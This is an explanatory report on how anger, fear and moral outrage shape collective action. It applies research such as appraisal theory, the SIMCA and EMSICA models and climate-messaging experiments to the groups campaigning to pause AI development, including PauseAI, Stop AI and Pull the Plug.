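# Anger, moral outrage and blame in activism about AI risk

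## What anger, fear and moral outrage are, and who is protesting about AI

Since 2023, several activist groups have campaigned to pause or end the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are mainly concerned that companies may build machines more capable than people and then lose control of them, and that humanity may not survive. The groups march, lobby legislators and sometimes block office doors. In each case, they have to decide how to describe the problem to strangers.

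A campaigner writing a leaflet could warn that AI may kill everyone, or could accuse named companies of gambling with readers' lives without asking them. The campaigner can use the same evidence for both, but only the accusation involves a claim that someone has done wrong. Research on emotion gives some reason to think that this difference changes what readers feel and how they then judge the danger. Most of that research concerns terrorism, bad investment advice or unfair treatment in a laboratory, so applying it to AI requires inference.

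### How anger and fear differ

Appraisal theory holds that an emotion follows from a person's judgements about an event rather than from the event itself. Two people who lose the same job can feel differently if one blames the manager and the other blames the economy. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) built on a 1985 study in which the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events behind them. Six judgements best distinguished the emotions: how pleasant the event was, how certain it was, how much attention it drew, how much effort it seemed to demand, whether people or circumstances controlled it, and who was responsible.

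Anger and fear involve different judgments about certainty, control and responsibility, although both are unpleasant and much earlier research on mood treated them as roughly interchangeable. Anger follows from judging that someone else is responsible for a wrong. An angry person feels sure about what happened, thinks a human being controlled it, and is inclined to confront whoever they hold responsible. Fear follows from judging that a harm is likely and hard to control. A frightened person does not know what will happen, feels that it depends on circumstances, and is inclined to avoid the harm or look for protection.

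The programmer Armin Ronacher made the same distinction in *Anger, Anxiety and Agency* (2026) when asking how people in the technology industry should feel about AI. Ronacher observed that people can be anxious without blaming anyone, but that anger needs a target. Ronacher also thought that anger appeals to people partly because having a villain is more comforting than uncertainty, and that with AI it is easy to pick the wrong one.

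Experimental evidence suggests that anger and fear respond to different features of a threat. Giner-Sorolla and Maitner (2013), in *Angry at the Unjust, Scared of the Powerful*, gave 60 British students a mock BBC article about a type of terrorist group. Some students read that the groups actively wanted to hurt Westerners, others that the harm was a by-product of other aims. Separately, the article described the groups as either rich and well armed or poor and small. Deliberate harm raised anger from 3.78 to 4.64 on a seven-point scale, and power raised fear from 3.39 to 4.51. Neither change had a significant effect on the other emotion.

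A second experiment, with 1,072 people from a panel representative of the United States, found the same pattern. Readers were about equally angry at hostile groups that wanted revenge for American exploitation and at those that acted out of hatred alone, but they were less angry at groups that did harm unintentionally. This is a problem for the accusing leaflet, because AI companies do not intend to kill anyone. An activist who wants readers to be angry has to accuse the companies of something other than malice, such as recklessness or failing to ask permission.

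The American respondents were also less willing to negotiate with the unjust groups and more willing to negotiate with the powerful ones. Terrorists are a poor stand-in for companies, but the result is relevant to campaigns that seek an agreement. People who were more afraid of a group were usually angrier at it too, with a correlation of 0.67, so a real leaflet will seldom produce fear without some anger, or anger without some fear.

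### What anger does to the sense of risk

Emotions also affect later judgements, which Lerner and Keltner called an appraisal tendency. Someone who is angry about one thing then sees other events as predictable and under human control, while someone who is afraid sees them as unpredictable and beyond control. Uncertainty and lack of control make a hazard seem risky, so Lerner and Keltner predicted that fear would raise estimates of risk and anger would lower them. The older view, that any bad mood makes people pessimistic, implies that both emotions would raise them.

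They tested this on 97 University of California undergraduates, who filled in questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and to anger. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, the students estimated how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, including strokes, floods and brain cancer. The only figure they were given was 50,000 deaths from car accidents. With both traits in one statistical model, more fearful students gave higher estimates and angrier students gave lower ones. The anger result was barely statistically significant, and a study of temperament cannot show that anger itself caused the lower estimates. Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported the same opposite effects when they induced the emotions experimentally. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of frightened people.

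A later experiment is closer to activism because the emotion and the risk had the same source. In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), Lerner, Baruch Fischhoff and co-workers studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two months after the attacks, the researchers asked participants to write about what made them most angry or most afraid, then showed them news articles and images chosen to deepen that feeling (Carpenter, *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, 2003). Fear raised participants' estimates of the risk of terrorism and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. Angry participants were also more hopeful that the country could prevent further attacks, and more inclined to support deporting foreigners without valid visas.

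This could be a serious problem for a movement whose whole message is about a risk. If the second leaflet makes readers angry at an AI company, they might think a catastrophe less likely than readers of the first leaflet do, and so lose their reason to care. But the same sense of control could also make the catastrophe seem preventable, and people have more reason to protest if they think a disaster is preventable. The 2003 results are consistent with both possibilities.

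Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans recruited online and got mixed results. Theirs was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before the team collected any data. Participants rated their own chances of experiencing various good and bad events in the future. After adjusting for fear and happiness, the team found that angrier people were more optimistic overall (a coefficient of 0.22), as the theory predicts. But when the team separated the events, angrier people were much more optimistic about good ones (0.68) and somewhat less optimistic about bad ones (−0.20). Without the adjustment, they were slightly less optimistic overall.

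Extinction is a bad event, so this replication does not support the idea that angry people are complacent about disaster. It does not refute the idea either, because the team measured temperament and deliberately left out the 2001 study that induced emotions. The worry about the accusing leaflet therefore rests mainly on the experiments that made people angry, especially the one after 11 September, which concerned an enemy who had already attacked.

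### Anger on other people's behalf

Researchers distinguish between several emotions that this report has so far called "anger". Personal anger is anger at a harm to oneself. Group-based anger is what people feel as members of a group that someone has wronged, even if they were not hurt themselves. The British students above, for example, answered as British citizens, and none had met the terrorists. Group-based anger is the kind of anger that matters most in the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA), a leading account of why people protest together. Moral outrage is anger at the violation of a moral standard, which people can feel even when the victims are strangers. Contempt differs from all three because a contemptuous person has given up on correcting the offender.

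Researchers disagree about whether moral outrage, meaning anger caused by the violation of a moral standard, is distinct from other kinds of anger. *Anger at unfairness* (Batson, Kennedy and colleagues, 2007) argued that psychologists had been too quick to use the term. Someone who looks outraged at an injustice may instead be angry about harm to themselves, or about harm to a victim they care about, which the paper called empathic anger. *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues, 2010), which Batson also worked on, tried to distinguish these explanations experimentally. Either the participant or a stranger was excluded, fairly or unfairly, from a pleasant experience. The resulting anger and retaliation fitted personal anger and revenge. The researchers found no evidence of moral outrage and concluded that others had exaggerated its prevalence and power.

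Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, used a different design and came to the opposite conclusion. At a university open day in Berlin, they gave 138 visitors a newspaper story about an elderly couple who invested in a fund on a bank employee's advice. In one version, the employee knew that the fund was unusually risky and took a bonus for selling it. In another, even experts had not known of the risk. The ending also varied, with the couple either losing a great deal or waiting and getting all their money back. The visitors' anger depended on what the employee had done. The couple's outcome had no significant effect on anger, but it did affect compassion. In a further experiment, about pharmaceutical research, the outcome again affected anger less than compassion.

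These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. O'Mara and colleagues compared a wrong against oneself with a wrong against a stranger, while Landmann and Hess varied the wrong and always made the victims strangers. A violation could easily be what angers onlookers, even if it angers its victim far more. If so, outrage on behalf of strangers is real but may motivate people less than its loud expression suggests.

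The Berlin story is also the closest match in this literature to the second leaflet. In it, a person who knows of a danger exposes others to it for gain, and readers are angry even when no harm results. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely could in principle still be angry that a company took the chance. The dispute over whose harm makes people angry applies oddly to AI risk, because when everyone is in danger, no one is a bystander. "Your life" can prompt personal anger, "our lives" can prompt group-based anger, and "without asking" refers to a broken standard. An activist who uses all three phrases cannot easily tell which one brought in a recruit.

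### The groups

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The organisation began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now coordinates national chapters on several continents, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation that runs its own campaigns. Its leader is Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist.

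Stop AI is the most radical of the groups in Transformer's November 2025 article *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

ControlAI, founded in 2023, is an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture. It lobbies legislators, mainly in Britain, and holds no demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* also credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons in March 2026.

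Stop the AI Race organises marches on company offices in San Francisco. Campbell (2026) reported dozens of people at its March 2026 protest in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi, the organiser of a march that July, expected about 200 people from 13 groups. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that around half would come from the kind of groups that oppose data centres.

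Pull the Plug is a British group founded at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a march that Pull the Plug and PauseAI held in London. Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, says the founders want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. *One year of PauseAI UK*, by PauseAI's British chapter, describes Pull the Plug as focused on the existing harms of AI, though Lurken told Transformer that the movement need not choose between present and future harms.

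### What "pause" and "racing" mean

A pause is a temporary halt to the training of new AI systems more powerful than the current ones. Existing chatbots would keep running. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, according to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*. PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers can prove that the technology is safe and keep it under democratic control.

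Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand, that the head of each company publicly promise to pause if every other major developer does too. By July 2026 this demand explicitly included China. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, found it unclear from the group's announcement of its March protest what should happen during the pause. The group has since also asked the city of San Francisco to enforce a halt.

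The weaker word "pacing" has spread through the industry. In July 2026, staff and executives of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking for the means to control the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a pause. In September, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace.

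All these proposals involve agreement because of racing, in which each company develops more powerful systems as fast as it can for fear that a rival will get there first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be safer if all slowed down. The word "race" is also common inside the companies. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

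In terms of appraisal theory, the word "race" is ambiguous. If a race is a situation that no company can leave on its own, circumstances are in control and the fitting response is closer to fear. But if particular executives chose to enter the race and choose every day to continue it, people can be angry at them.

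## How injustice, shared identity and belief in success lead people to act together

Someone who is furious with the head of an AI company may still skip a protest march because they think it will change nothing, or because they feel that protesters are not their sort of people. Psychologists therefore treat anger as only one cause of collective action, which is anything people do as members of a group to change that group's situation or reach a shared goal, such as signing a petition or blockading a building.

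Earlier researchers tried to explain protest by hardship, with little success. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, recall a 1949 study in which American military policemen were more satisfied with their promotions than men in the air corps, who rose much faster. The policemen did not compare themselves with airmen, so they did not feel deprived. Theorists concluded that people protest when they feel their group has been treated unjustly. In the 1970s, critics objected that injustice exists in almost every society and so cannot explain why protest breaks out in some places but not others. They thought protest depended on organisation and resources, and that people joined when they expected to gain from it.

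### Two routes to protest

Anger at injustice and belief in success long looked like rival explanations for why people act together. *Put your money where your mouth is!* (van Zomeren, Spears and colleagues, 2004) tested whether both could be true at once, in three experiments with members of disadvantaged groups. In the first explanation, people judge that their group has suffered an injustice, become angry on its behalf, and want to act because they are angry. In the second, they want to act because they believe their group can reach its goal by acting together, a belief called group efficacy. Group efficacy differs from general optimism, since someone can expect a disaster if nobody acts and still think that a determined group could prevent it.

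The first experiment varied how fair a procedure was, the second whether other members of the group shared the participant's opinion, and the third whether other members were willing to act. Unfairness and shared opinion made people more inclined to take part in collective action by making them angrier, while other members' willingness to act did so by strengthening their belief that the group could succeed, known as group efficacy.

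These results suggest that a leaflet's complaint that AI companies are gambling with people's lives "without asking" could move readers to act by making them angry, because it is a complaint about procedure. A poll showing that most people distrust the companies should also make readers angrier, because they learn that others share their opinion. To believe that protest could work, they would need to see other people acting. The marches in London and San Francisco were small for a demand that concerns every major AI developer in the world.

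The experiments measured what people felt inclined to do, and they concerned existing groups. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Explaining radical group behaviour* that early research on the two routes also focused mainly on socially accepted forms of protest.

### What shared identity adds

The 2008 review added a third cause, social identity, and named the result the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA). Social identity is the part of people's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. In the model, it leads to action directly, because committed members feel they ought to do what the group does. It also leads to action indirectly, because people who identify with a group are more likely to be angry at a wrong done to it and feel more powerful for having others with them.

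To test the model, van Zomeren and colleagues combined 182 independent samples from earlier research: 65 on injustice, 53 on efficacy and 64 on identity. The average correlation with collective action was 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity. A correlation of 1 would mean that one thing predicts the other perfectly, and psychologists usually call 0.3 medium-sized. Alone, each cause accounts for 12 to 14 per cent of the differences between people in how far they support or join protests. The correlations varied considerably between samples. For injustice, they ranged from −0.28 to 0.73.

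Injustice and efficacy predicted action better when the disadvantage was incidental, such as a new tax or a wind farm planned next to someone's village, than when it was structural, such as discrimination against women. The figures were 0.41 and 0.28 for injustice, and 0.39 and 0.25 for efficacy. Identity predicted action against both kinds of disadvantage equally well. The proposed explanation is that people get used to long-standing inequality, or come to see it as natural, while a new imposition can still make them angry and looks easier to reverse.

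AI risk is a new and specific issue, so it is more like the wind farm than like discrimination. This suggests that anger and efficacy should both matter a great deal to the pause groups. But villagers can lobby a council and have a good chance of stopping a wind farm, while stopping an international race between some of the richest companies in the world looks at least as hard as reforming a social structure.

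### Politicised identity

The kind of identity also matters. Someone who identifies as a feminist, rather than only as a woman, has a politicised identity, meaning that she sees herself as a member of a group engaged in a public struggle. In the 2008 data, politicised identities had an average correlation of 0.43 with collective action, compared with 0.34 for other identities. The researchers attributed this to an inner obligation that members of a movement feel to take part in its activities. They also thought that taking part helps to create the identity, since people who protest meet other activists and learn that the public and the authorities are involved in the dispute.

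According to *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* (Sabucedo, Dono and colleagues, 2019), someone with a politicised identity identifies with a deprived group, holds an outside party responsible for the group's grievances, and believes that collective action can put things right. If this is correct, a campaign that warned people about AI but named nobody who had caused the danger or failed to prevent it might persuade many readers and still have trouble turning them into activists.

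### Why felt injustice predicts action better than judged injustice

A person can judge that something is unfair without feeling much about it. Researchers measure the judgement with statements such as "I think the way we are treated is unfair", and the feeling with questions about anger, resentment or dissatisfaction. In the 2008 analysis, the average correlation with collective action was 0.49 for felt injustice and 0.34 for judged injustice. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for participants' ages and whether the study was an experiment.

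Their explanation comes from the appraisal theory described earlier. People can know that their group is worse off without blaming anyone, and may even think the inequality is legitimate. Anger involves blaming someone, so an angry person is already partway to acting.

Part of the gap may arise because people who care a great deal about an issue are likely both to report strong feelings about it and to say that they would protest, so a question about anger may partly measure how much they care. The comparison still suggests that persuading readers that AI companies ought to have asked the public first helps a campaigner less than it seems, since many people could agree with that and still not act.

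### Moral conviction

Some people protest about things that have not happened to them, and some say they would protest whatever the chances of success. SIMCA did not explain this well. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears later added moral convictions to the model, defined as strong and absolute stances on moral issues. Because such a stance allows no exceptions, people who hold it feel driven to change any situation that violates it.

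A much larger meta-analysis included this motive. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, collected 1,235 effects from 403 samples totalling 123,707 participants. Injustice, efficacy, identity and morality each had a medium-sized association with collective action, even after accounting for the other three. The strongest specific motives were felt injustice, politicised identity and moral conviction. All four motives also predicted action by advantaged people on behalf of disadvantaged ones, which is relevant to AI risk activists because most of them have not yet suffered the harm they are protesting.

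In the resulting "dual chamber" model, identity and morality come first and influence each other, and both lead to action directly as well as through injustice and efficacy. The online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, first refits SIMCA without morality. In that version, identity's indirect effect on action is larger through injustice (0.140) than through efficacy (0.085). Adding morality reduces these effects to 0.020 and 0.048, respectively. Much of the anger that SIMCA explains by group membership may therefore come from moral beliefs that members happen to share.

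Adding morality did not improve predictions of action itself. The models with and without it each explained about 27 per cent of the differences between people. The evidence on morality is also mostly Western, since only 4 of the 81 effects came from countries the researchers coded as non-Western.

### When the group does not exist yet

In SIMCA, people first belong to a group and then become angry or hopeful as members of it. Thomas, Mavor and McGarty (2012), in *Social Identities Facilitate and Encapsulate Action-Relevant Constructs*, tested the opposite order, which they call the encapsulation model of social identity in collective action (EMSICA). In this model, someone comes across an injustice, feels outraged, and thinks that like-minded people could do something about it. When they find that others have reacted the same way, they begin to think of themselves and the others as "we".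 The outrage and hope become part of what being a member means, and this new identity leads to action.

The researchers surveyed 305 Australians in three samples: members of the public approached in places such as bus stations, psychology students, and other people on a university campus. Participants read a short description of Water for Life, a United Nations campaign for safe drinking water, and ticked a box to say whether they supported its aims. They then reported how far they identified with its supporters, how outraged they felt about the situation of people in developing countries, whether they thought the campaign could succeed, and whether they would sign a petition, give money or attend a rally.

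Both models fitted the answers about equally well. A strict version of EMSICA, in which outrage and efficacy lead to action only by creating an identity, fitted badly, but the fit improved once the researchers allowed outrage to have a direct effect as well. In SIMCA, identity had a significant indirect effect through outrage but not through efficacy. All the data came from one questionnaire completed at a single moment, so they cannot show which feeling came first. Thomas and colleagues thought that each order probably occurs in some circumstances. They also acknowledged that their example may have favoured EMSICA, because many participants were hearing of Water for Life for the first time and had no identity as supporters before they ticked the box.

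That may make it a good guide to AI risk. A woman who learns that her employer pays women less already belongs to the wronged group, and she probably knows other women at work. If a company builds a machine that it cannot control, the threatened group is everyone, including the company's own staff. Few people think of being human as a political allegiance, and there is no rival group to set it against. Most of the people under threat also haven't suffered anything yet. So a stranger who picks up a leaflet about extinction does not already belong to a wronged group that they could be angry for. If they become an activist, they probably react to the threat first and come to identify with a group afterwards.

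Thomas and colleagues use the term "opinion-based group" for people united by a shared view, such as being for or against abortion, and they report that identifying with such groups predicts political action very well. PauseAI fits this description, since its chapters on several continents have little else in common. In *MOBILISE*, a more recent model that tries to integrate research on collective action, people similarly develop a group consciousness by coming to share a grievance, and that consciousness is the most immediate cause of action.

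SIMCA may still describe some of the people at AI protests. Residents who oppose a data centre already share a neighbourhood, and illustrators who object to image generators share a profession. The 2008 analysis found that injustice predicted action especially well in occupational groups such as students, farmers and nurses (0.46). A movement that recruits such residents and illustrators can draw on identities they already have, though their grievances may have little to do with extinction.

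### The model as equations

SIMCA's predictions are precise enough to write down. The 2008 analysis estimated them from 27 samples, with 3,084 participants, in which researchers had measured all three causes. With every quantity in standard deviations, the estimates are:

```
anger    = 0.26 × identity + other causes
efficacy = 0.19 × identity + other causes
action   = 0.21 × identity + 0.28 × anger + 0.28 × efficacy + other causes
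```

A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. According to the last equation, if two people are alike in identity and efficacy but one is a standard deviation angrier, the angrier one will on average be 0.28 standard deviations more inclined to act. The total effect of identity is its direct effect plus the two indirect ones: 0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28), or about 0.34.

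Suppose the accusing leaflet makes readers half a standard deviation angrier without changing their belief in success. If we assume, for illustration, that the coefficients describe cause and effect, readers' inclination to act would rise by 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile.

But a leaflet that describes AI companies as rich, reckless and indifferent to public opinion might also persuade readers that nobody can stop them. If efficacy falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, the gain is halved to 0.07. If efficacy falls by as much as anger rises, the two effects cancel, because their coefficients are the same. Any larger fall would leave readers less inclined to act than before they read the leaflet.

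In the same 27 samples, angrier people had slightly higher group efficacy, with a correlation of 0.12. In SIMCA, the two are correlated only because both depend on identity. That would produce a correlation of about 0.05, so the model leaves out a small positive link. Theorists have proposed reasons for both a positive and a negative link. People who feel that their group is strong may be freer to feel angry, but people who are sure of success may stop dwelling on the injustice and leave the work to others. The overall correlation gives no reason to think that anger usually makes people despair, though it cannot rule out that a particular message does.

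Under EMSICA, outrage and efficacy also determine whether readers come to identify with the movement at all. In the Water for Life data, each extra point of outrage on an 11-point scale went with an indirect rise, through identity, of 0.18 points in intention to act. For efficacy, the indirect rise was 0.29 points. Outrage also had a direct effect, so these figures do not show that efficacy matters more overall. They do suggest that readers who doubt the movement can succeed are less likely to see themselves as members, as well as less likely to attend the next march.

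Both sets of equations treat the effects as additive, so anger adds the same amount whether or not people believe they can succeed. Van Zomeren and colleagues suspected that this is too simple, and suggested that people who identify weakly with a group may respond more to the prospect of success, while those who identify strongly may respond more to felt injustice. If so, an angry speech could work well at a PauseAI meeting but poorly on passers-by, who might first want to know whether similar campaigns have ever succeeded.

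### How well the model predicts what people do

Most studies of collective action ask people what they would do. Their answers can be informative. In one study of Dutch farmers, intentions to join demonstrations and blockades predicted well whether the farmers had done so two years later. But in the two meta-analyses, the motives in the model correlate less strongly, on average, with behaviour than with intentions.

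| Motive | Intention, van Zomeren and colleagues | Behaviour, same analysis | Intention or support, Agostini and van Zomeren | Behaviour, same analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Group efficacy | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Identity | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Morality | – | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Injustice loses more than a third of its predictive power in both analyses. If the effect of anger in the worked example shrank in proportion to the 2008 figures, the gain of 0.14 standard deviations would fall to about 0.08. Morality appears to lose none, but that figure is based on only ten effects. "Behaviour" here also includes people's own reports of past actions, and someone who marched last year may be angry now partly because of what happened on the march.

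Most of the data behind the model are correlations, which could arise because anger leads to protest, because protest makes people angrier, or because some third thing causes both. To address this, the 2008 analysis compared studies that allowed causal conclusions with those that did not. The average correlations were almost the same for injustice (0.37 and 0.36) and for efficacy (0.36 in both), and the researchers took this as evidence that anger and efficacy cause action. The evidence is weak, since the two sets of studies differed in many other ways. The 2021 analysis classified only six to nine effects as causal for each motive. For injustice, the nine causal effects averaged 0.29, with a margin of error running from 0.15 to 0.41. It seems fairly safe to say that anger at injustice has some effect on action, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

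Following the same people over time gives a better idea of what comes first. In *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally*, Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020) used a nationally representative panel with 2,574 members of disadvantaged groups and 13,367 members of advantaged ones. People who identified more strongly with their group later showed increases in perceived injustice, efficacy and support for collective action. Perceived injustice, but not efficacy, accounted for part of the link between identity and later support. This is the order SIMCA predicts, at least in established social groups. The study cannot show what happens when strangers form a new group around an opinion, which is the case EMSICA describes and the one closest to AI risk.

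Studies of real demonstrations are rare. Sabucedo and colleagues interviewed 270 protesters at a rally in Madrid in May 2017, where the left-wing party Podemos was calling for a vote of no confidence in the prime minister. They also interviewed 261 people nearby who could easily have joined but had not. They added ideology and moral obligation to the usual causes, and their model predicted participation better than SIMCA did. Moral obligation is the belief that one must act on one's values. It differs from moral conviction because someone can be sure that something is wrong without feeling bound to act. However, the protesters answered during the protest, when a sense of duty may be strongest.

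### Which kind of success people have to believe in

Efficacy is the least settled part of the model, partly because researchers have meant different things by it. Sabucedo and colleagues objected to measuring whether people expect a protest to achieve its aims at once, since protests very rarely do. They asked instead about achievements such as making the public aware of a problem. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) separates political efficacy both from the belief that an action will strengthen a movement's identity and from participative efficacy, the belief that one's own participation makes a difference. Participative efficacy is a particular problem for a movement that wants to save everyone, because people who stay at home would benefit from a successful pause in AI development as much as those who marched for it.

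Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues (2025), in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, surveyed 587 people in Chile and 438 in Italy to compare several kinds of efficacy. They asked whether people felt in control of their own lives, whether they thought their group could reach its goals, and whether they thought particular kinds of action work. They also allowed for anger. People who identified more strongly with their group were more willing to take part in socially accepted protest, partly because they had more faith in both the group and that type of action. The surveys were correlational, like most of the others, but they show that the two beliefs can contribute separately. If someone thinks PauseAI is a capable organisation but marches are a waste of time, an invitation to write to a legislator would suit them better.

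The political setting also seems to matter. Grigoryev, Gallyamova and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action against corruption in Western and non-Western countries*, surveyed 2,316 people in Nigeria, Russia, India, Spain, the United States and Germany about protesting against political corruption. Corruption is a useful comparison for AI risk because it harms a whole society rather than one group within it. Across the six countries, people intended to protest more when they were angrier at the system, felt more morally obliged to act or identified more with their country. Perceived efficacy was linked to this intention only where people saw their country as less corrupt. Where they saw more corruption, those who intended to protest apparently had reasons other than expecting to win. The finding about national identity is encouraging for the pause groups because it suggests that a very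 broad "we" can support protest, although humanity has much less of what unites a nation, such as a flag, a government and a shared history.

Committed activists may also change what they count as success. *If it matters for the group then it matters to me* followed activists who protested against the Iraq war. At first, those who identified more strongly as activists were more willing to act, partly because they thought protest would help to achieve the group's goals. After the movement failed to get the troops withdrawn, those who identified most strongly attached less importance to influencing the government's decisions. A pause movement could likewise survive years of failure with a core of members who value protest for other reasons. Van Zomeren and colleagues suggested that people with weaker ties to a group care more about whether it can win. If so, the movement would find it harder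 to recruit newcomers.

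## Whether anger moves people to act more than fear does

SIMCA includes anger as a direct cause of protest but does not include fear. Campaigners who warn strangers about extinction will probably frighten more of them than they anger, so it matters whether fear discourages people from protesting. Psychologists who study conflict between groups have generally expected that it does, because fear inclines people to avoid a threat. Studies of elections and climate change have compared the two emotions more directly, with mixed results.

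Some of the disagreement comes from treating attention, policy support and action as the same outcome. People can notice a message without changing their opinion of any policy, or support a policy for years without spending any time on it. Anger seems to be better than fear at getting people to pass a message on and, less certainly, at winning support for a policy. It is much less clear whether anger is better at getting people to do things that take time, money or personal risk.

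### Attention

Political scientists often explain the effects of emotion with affective intelligence theory. *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout* (Phillips and Plutzer, 2023) summarises the theory as holding that anger and enthusiasm strengthen people's motivation to keep doing what they already do, while fear interrupts their routines and prompts them to look for information about the threat. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that fits this account, in which anxious citizens looked for more political information and angry ones were more distrustful of new information.

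This could favour the warning leaflet. Most people have never heard the argument that a company might lose control of a machine more capable than its makers, and following it takes some patience. A frightened reader may be more willing to look into it than an angry one who has already decided whom to blame.

Anger is better than fear at getting people to pass a message on. Algan and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in tweets about climate change posted between 2013 and 2023, then analysed about 1.1 million of them, controlling for who posted each tweet and in which month. Angry tweets received about 50 per cent more retweets than unemotional ones, and fearful tweets about 19 per cent more. On the official accounts of the two main American parties, angry tweets received 37 per cent more, while fear made no detectable difference.

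However, a retweet takes one click, and many people who share an angry tweet probably agreed with it already. The figures are also correlations, and angry tweets may differ from others in ways that affect sharing, such as being about more dramatic events.

### Support for policies

Algan and colleagues also ran an experiment on climate change, the closest this literature comes to a test of the two leaflets. In November and December 2024, they randomly assigned Americans to watch videos intended to cause anger, fear or calm, or to watch nothing. The participants resembled the national population in age, sex, income and race.

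Both the angry and the frightening videos were about Californian wildfires, and each lasted about a minute. One group watched a frightening video of a woman trapped in her car by a forest fire, with dramatic music and written warnings but no mention of anyone at fault. The other group watched an angry video about the destruction and the victims of a fire that started because PG&E, a Californian electricity company, had not maintained its ageing equipment. They also learned that the company had faced 84 homicide charges. Participants then answered questions about climate change, watched another video of the same kind, and rated their emotions.

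The table gives the effects compared with watching nothing, in standard deviations added up over several questions. The standard errors, in brackets, show how uncertain each estimate is. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Outcome | Anger video | Fear video |
|---|---|---|
| General attitudes, such as believing that people cause climate change | 0.38 (0.10) | 0.05 (0.10) |
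| Support for climate policies | 0.72 (0.24) | 0.17 (0.24) |
| Support for climate policies that redistribute money | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.08) |
| Willingness to eat less meat and take fewer flights | 0.23 (0.08) | 0.13 (0.08) |

The anger video had a significant effect on every outcome, while the fear video had no significant effect on any. The effect on policy support is smaller than it looks, because the measure adds up answers to eight questions on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on petrol cars. The average shift per question was about 0.09 standard deviations. In total, the anger video moved viewers about an eighth of the distance between Donald Trump's voters and Kamala Harris's, which is still a lot for a one-minute film.

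The fear video did affect answers to some questions. People who saw it were more willing to fly less themselves (0.10, compared with 0.12 for the anger video) and more likely to think that everyone should fly less (0.16, compared with 0.13). On willingness to change one's own habits in general, the two videos differed by only 0.10, which is too close to the standard errors to show that anger did better. The evidence that anger moves people more than fear does is stronger for opinions than for personal sacrifice.

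The experiment also doesn't clearly show that anger itself was responsible. The anger video gave viewers information that the fear video left out, including who caused the fire and what prosecutors did about it, and those facts might have changed viewers' minds whatever they felt. This may not matter to a campaigner, since the accusing leaflet would also contain facts about companies. But the experiment is better evidence for telling people who is at fault than for making them angry by any means available.

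The paper is an unfinished draft, and it gives the number of participants as 6,366 in one place and 5,390 in another. Each analysis in the table includes about 3,000. The researchers excluded people who did not finish their video, but the comparison group had no video to watch, so those who remained in the video groups may have been more patient or more interested. Algan and colleagues report only small overall differences in how many people dropped out. This problem matters less when comparing anger with fear, because both groups had videos to finish.

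A British study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Gradidge and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 adults how strongly they were feeling each of ten emotions, and then asked about climate change. Anger did not predict support for climate policies, while fear predicted more support and dread predicted less.

These emotions were incidental, meaning they were not necessarily about the climate. Someone might have been angry about a parking ticket, so it is not surprising that anger failed to predict views on carbon taxes. The study is therefore weak evidence against the tactic of accusing companies of causing climate change. Its result for dread is still a reason for caution, because researchers often treat fear, worry, anxiety and dread as much the same thing. An activist who writes that humanity is almost certainly doomed may not produce the kind of fear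 that was associated with more support.

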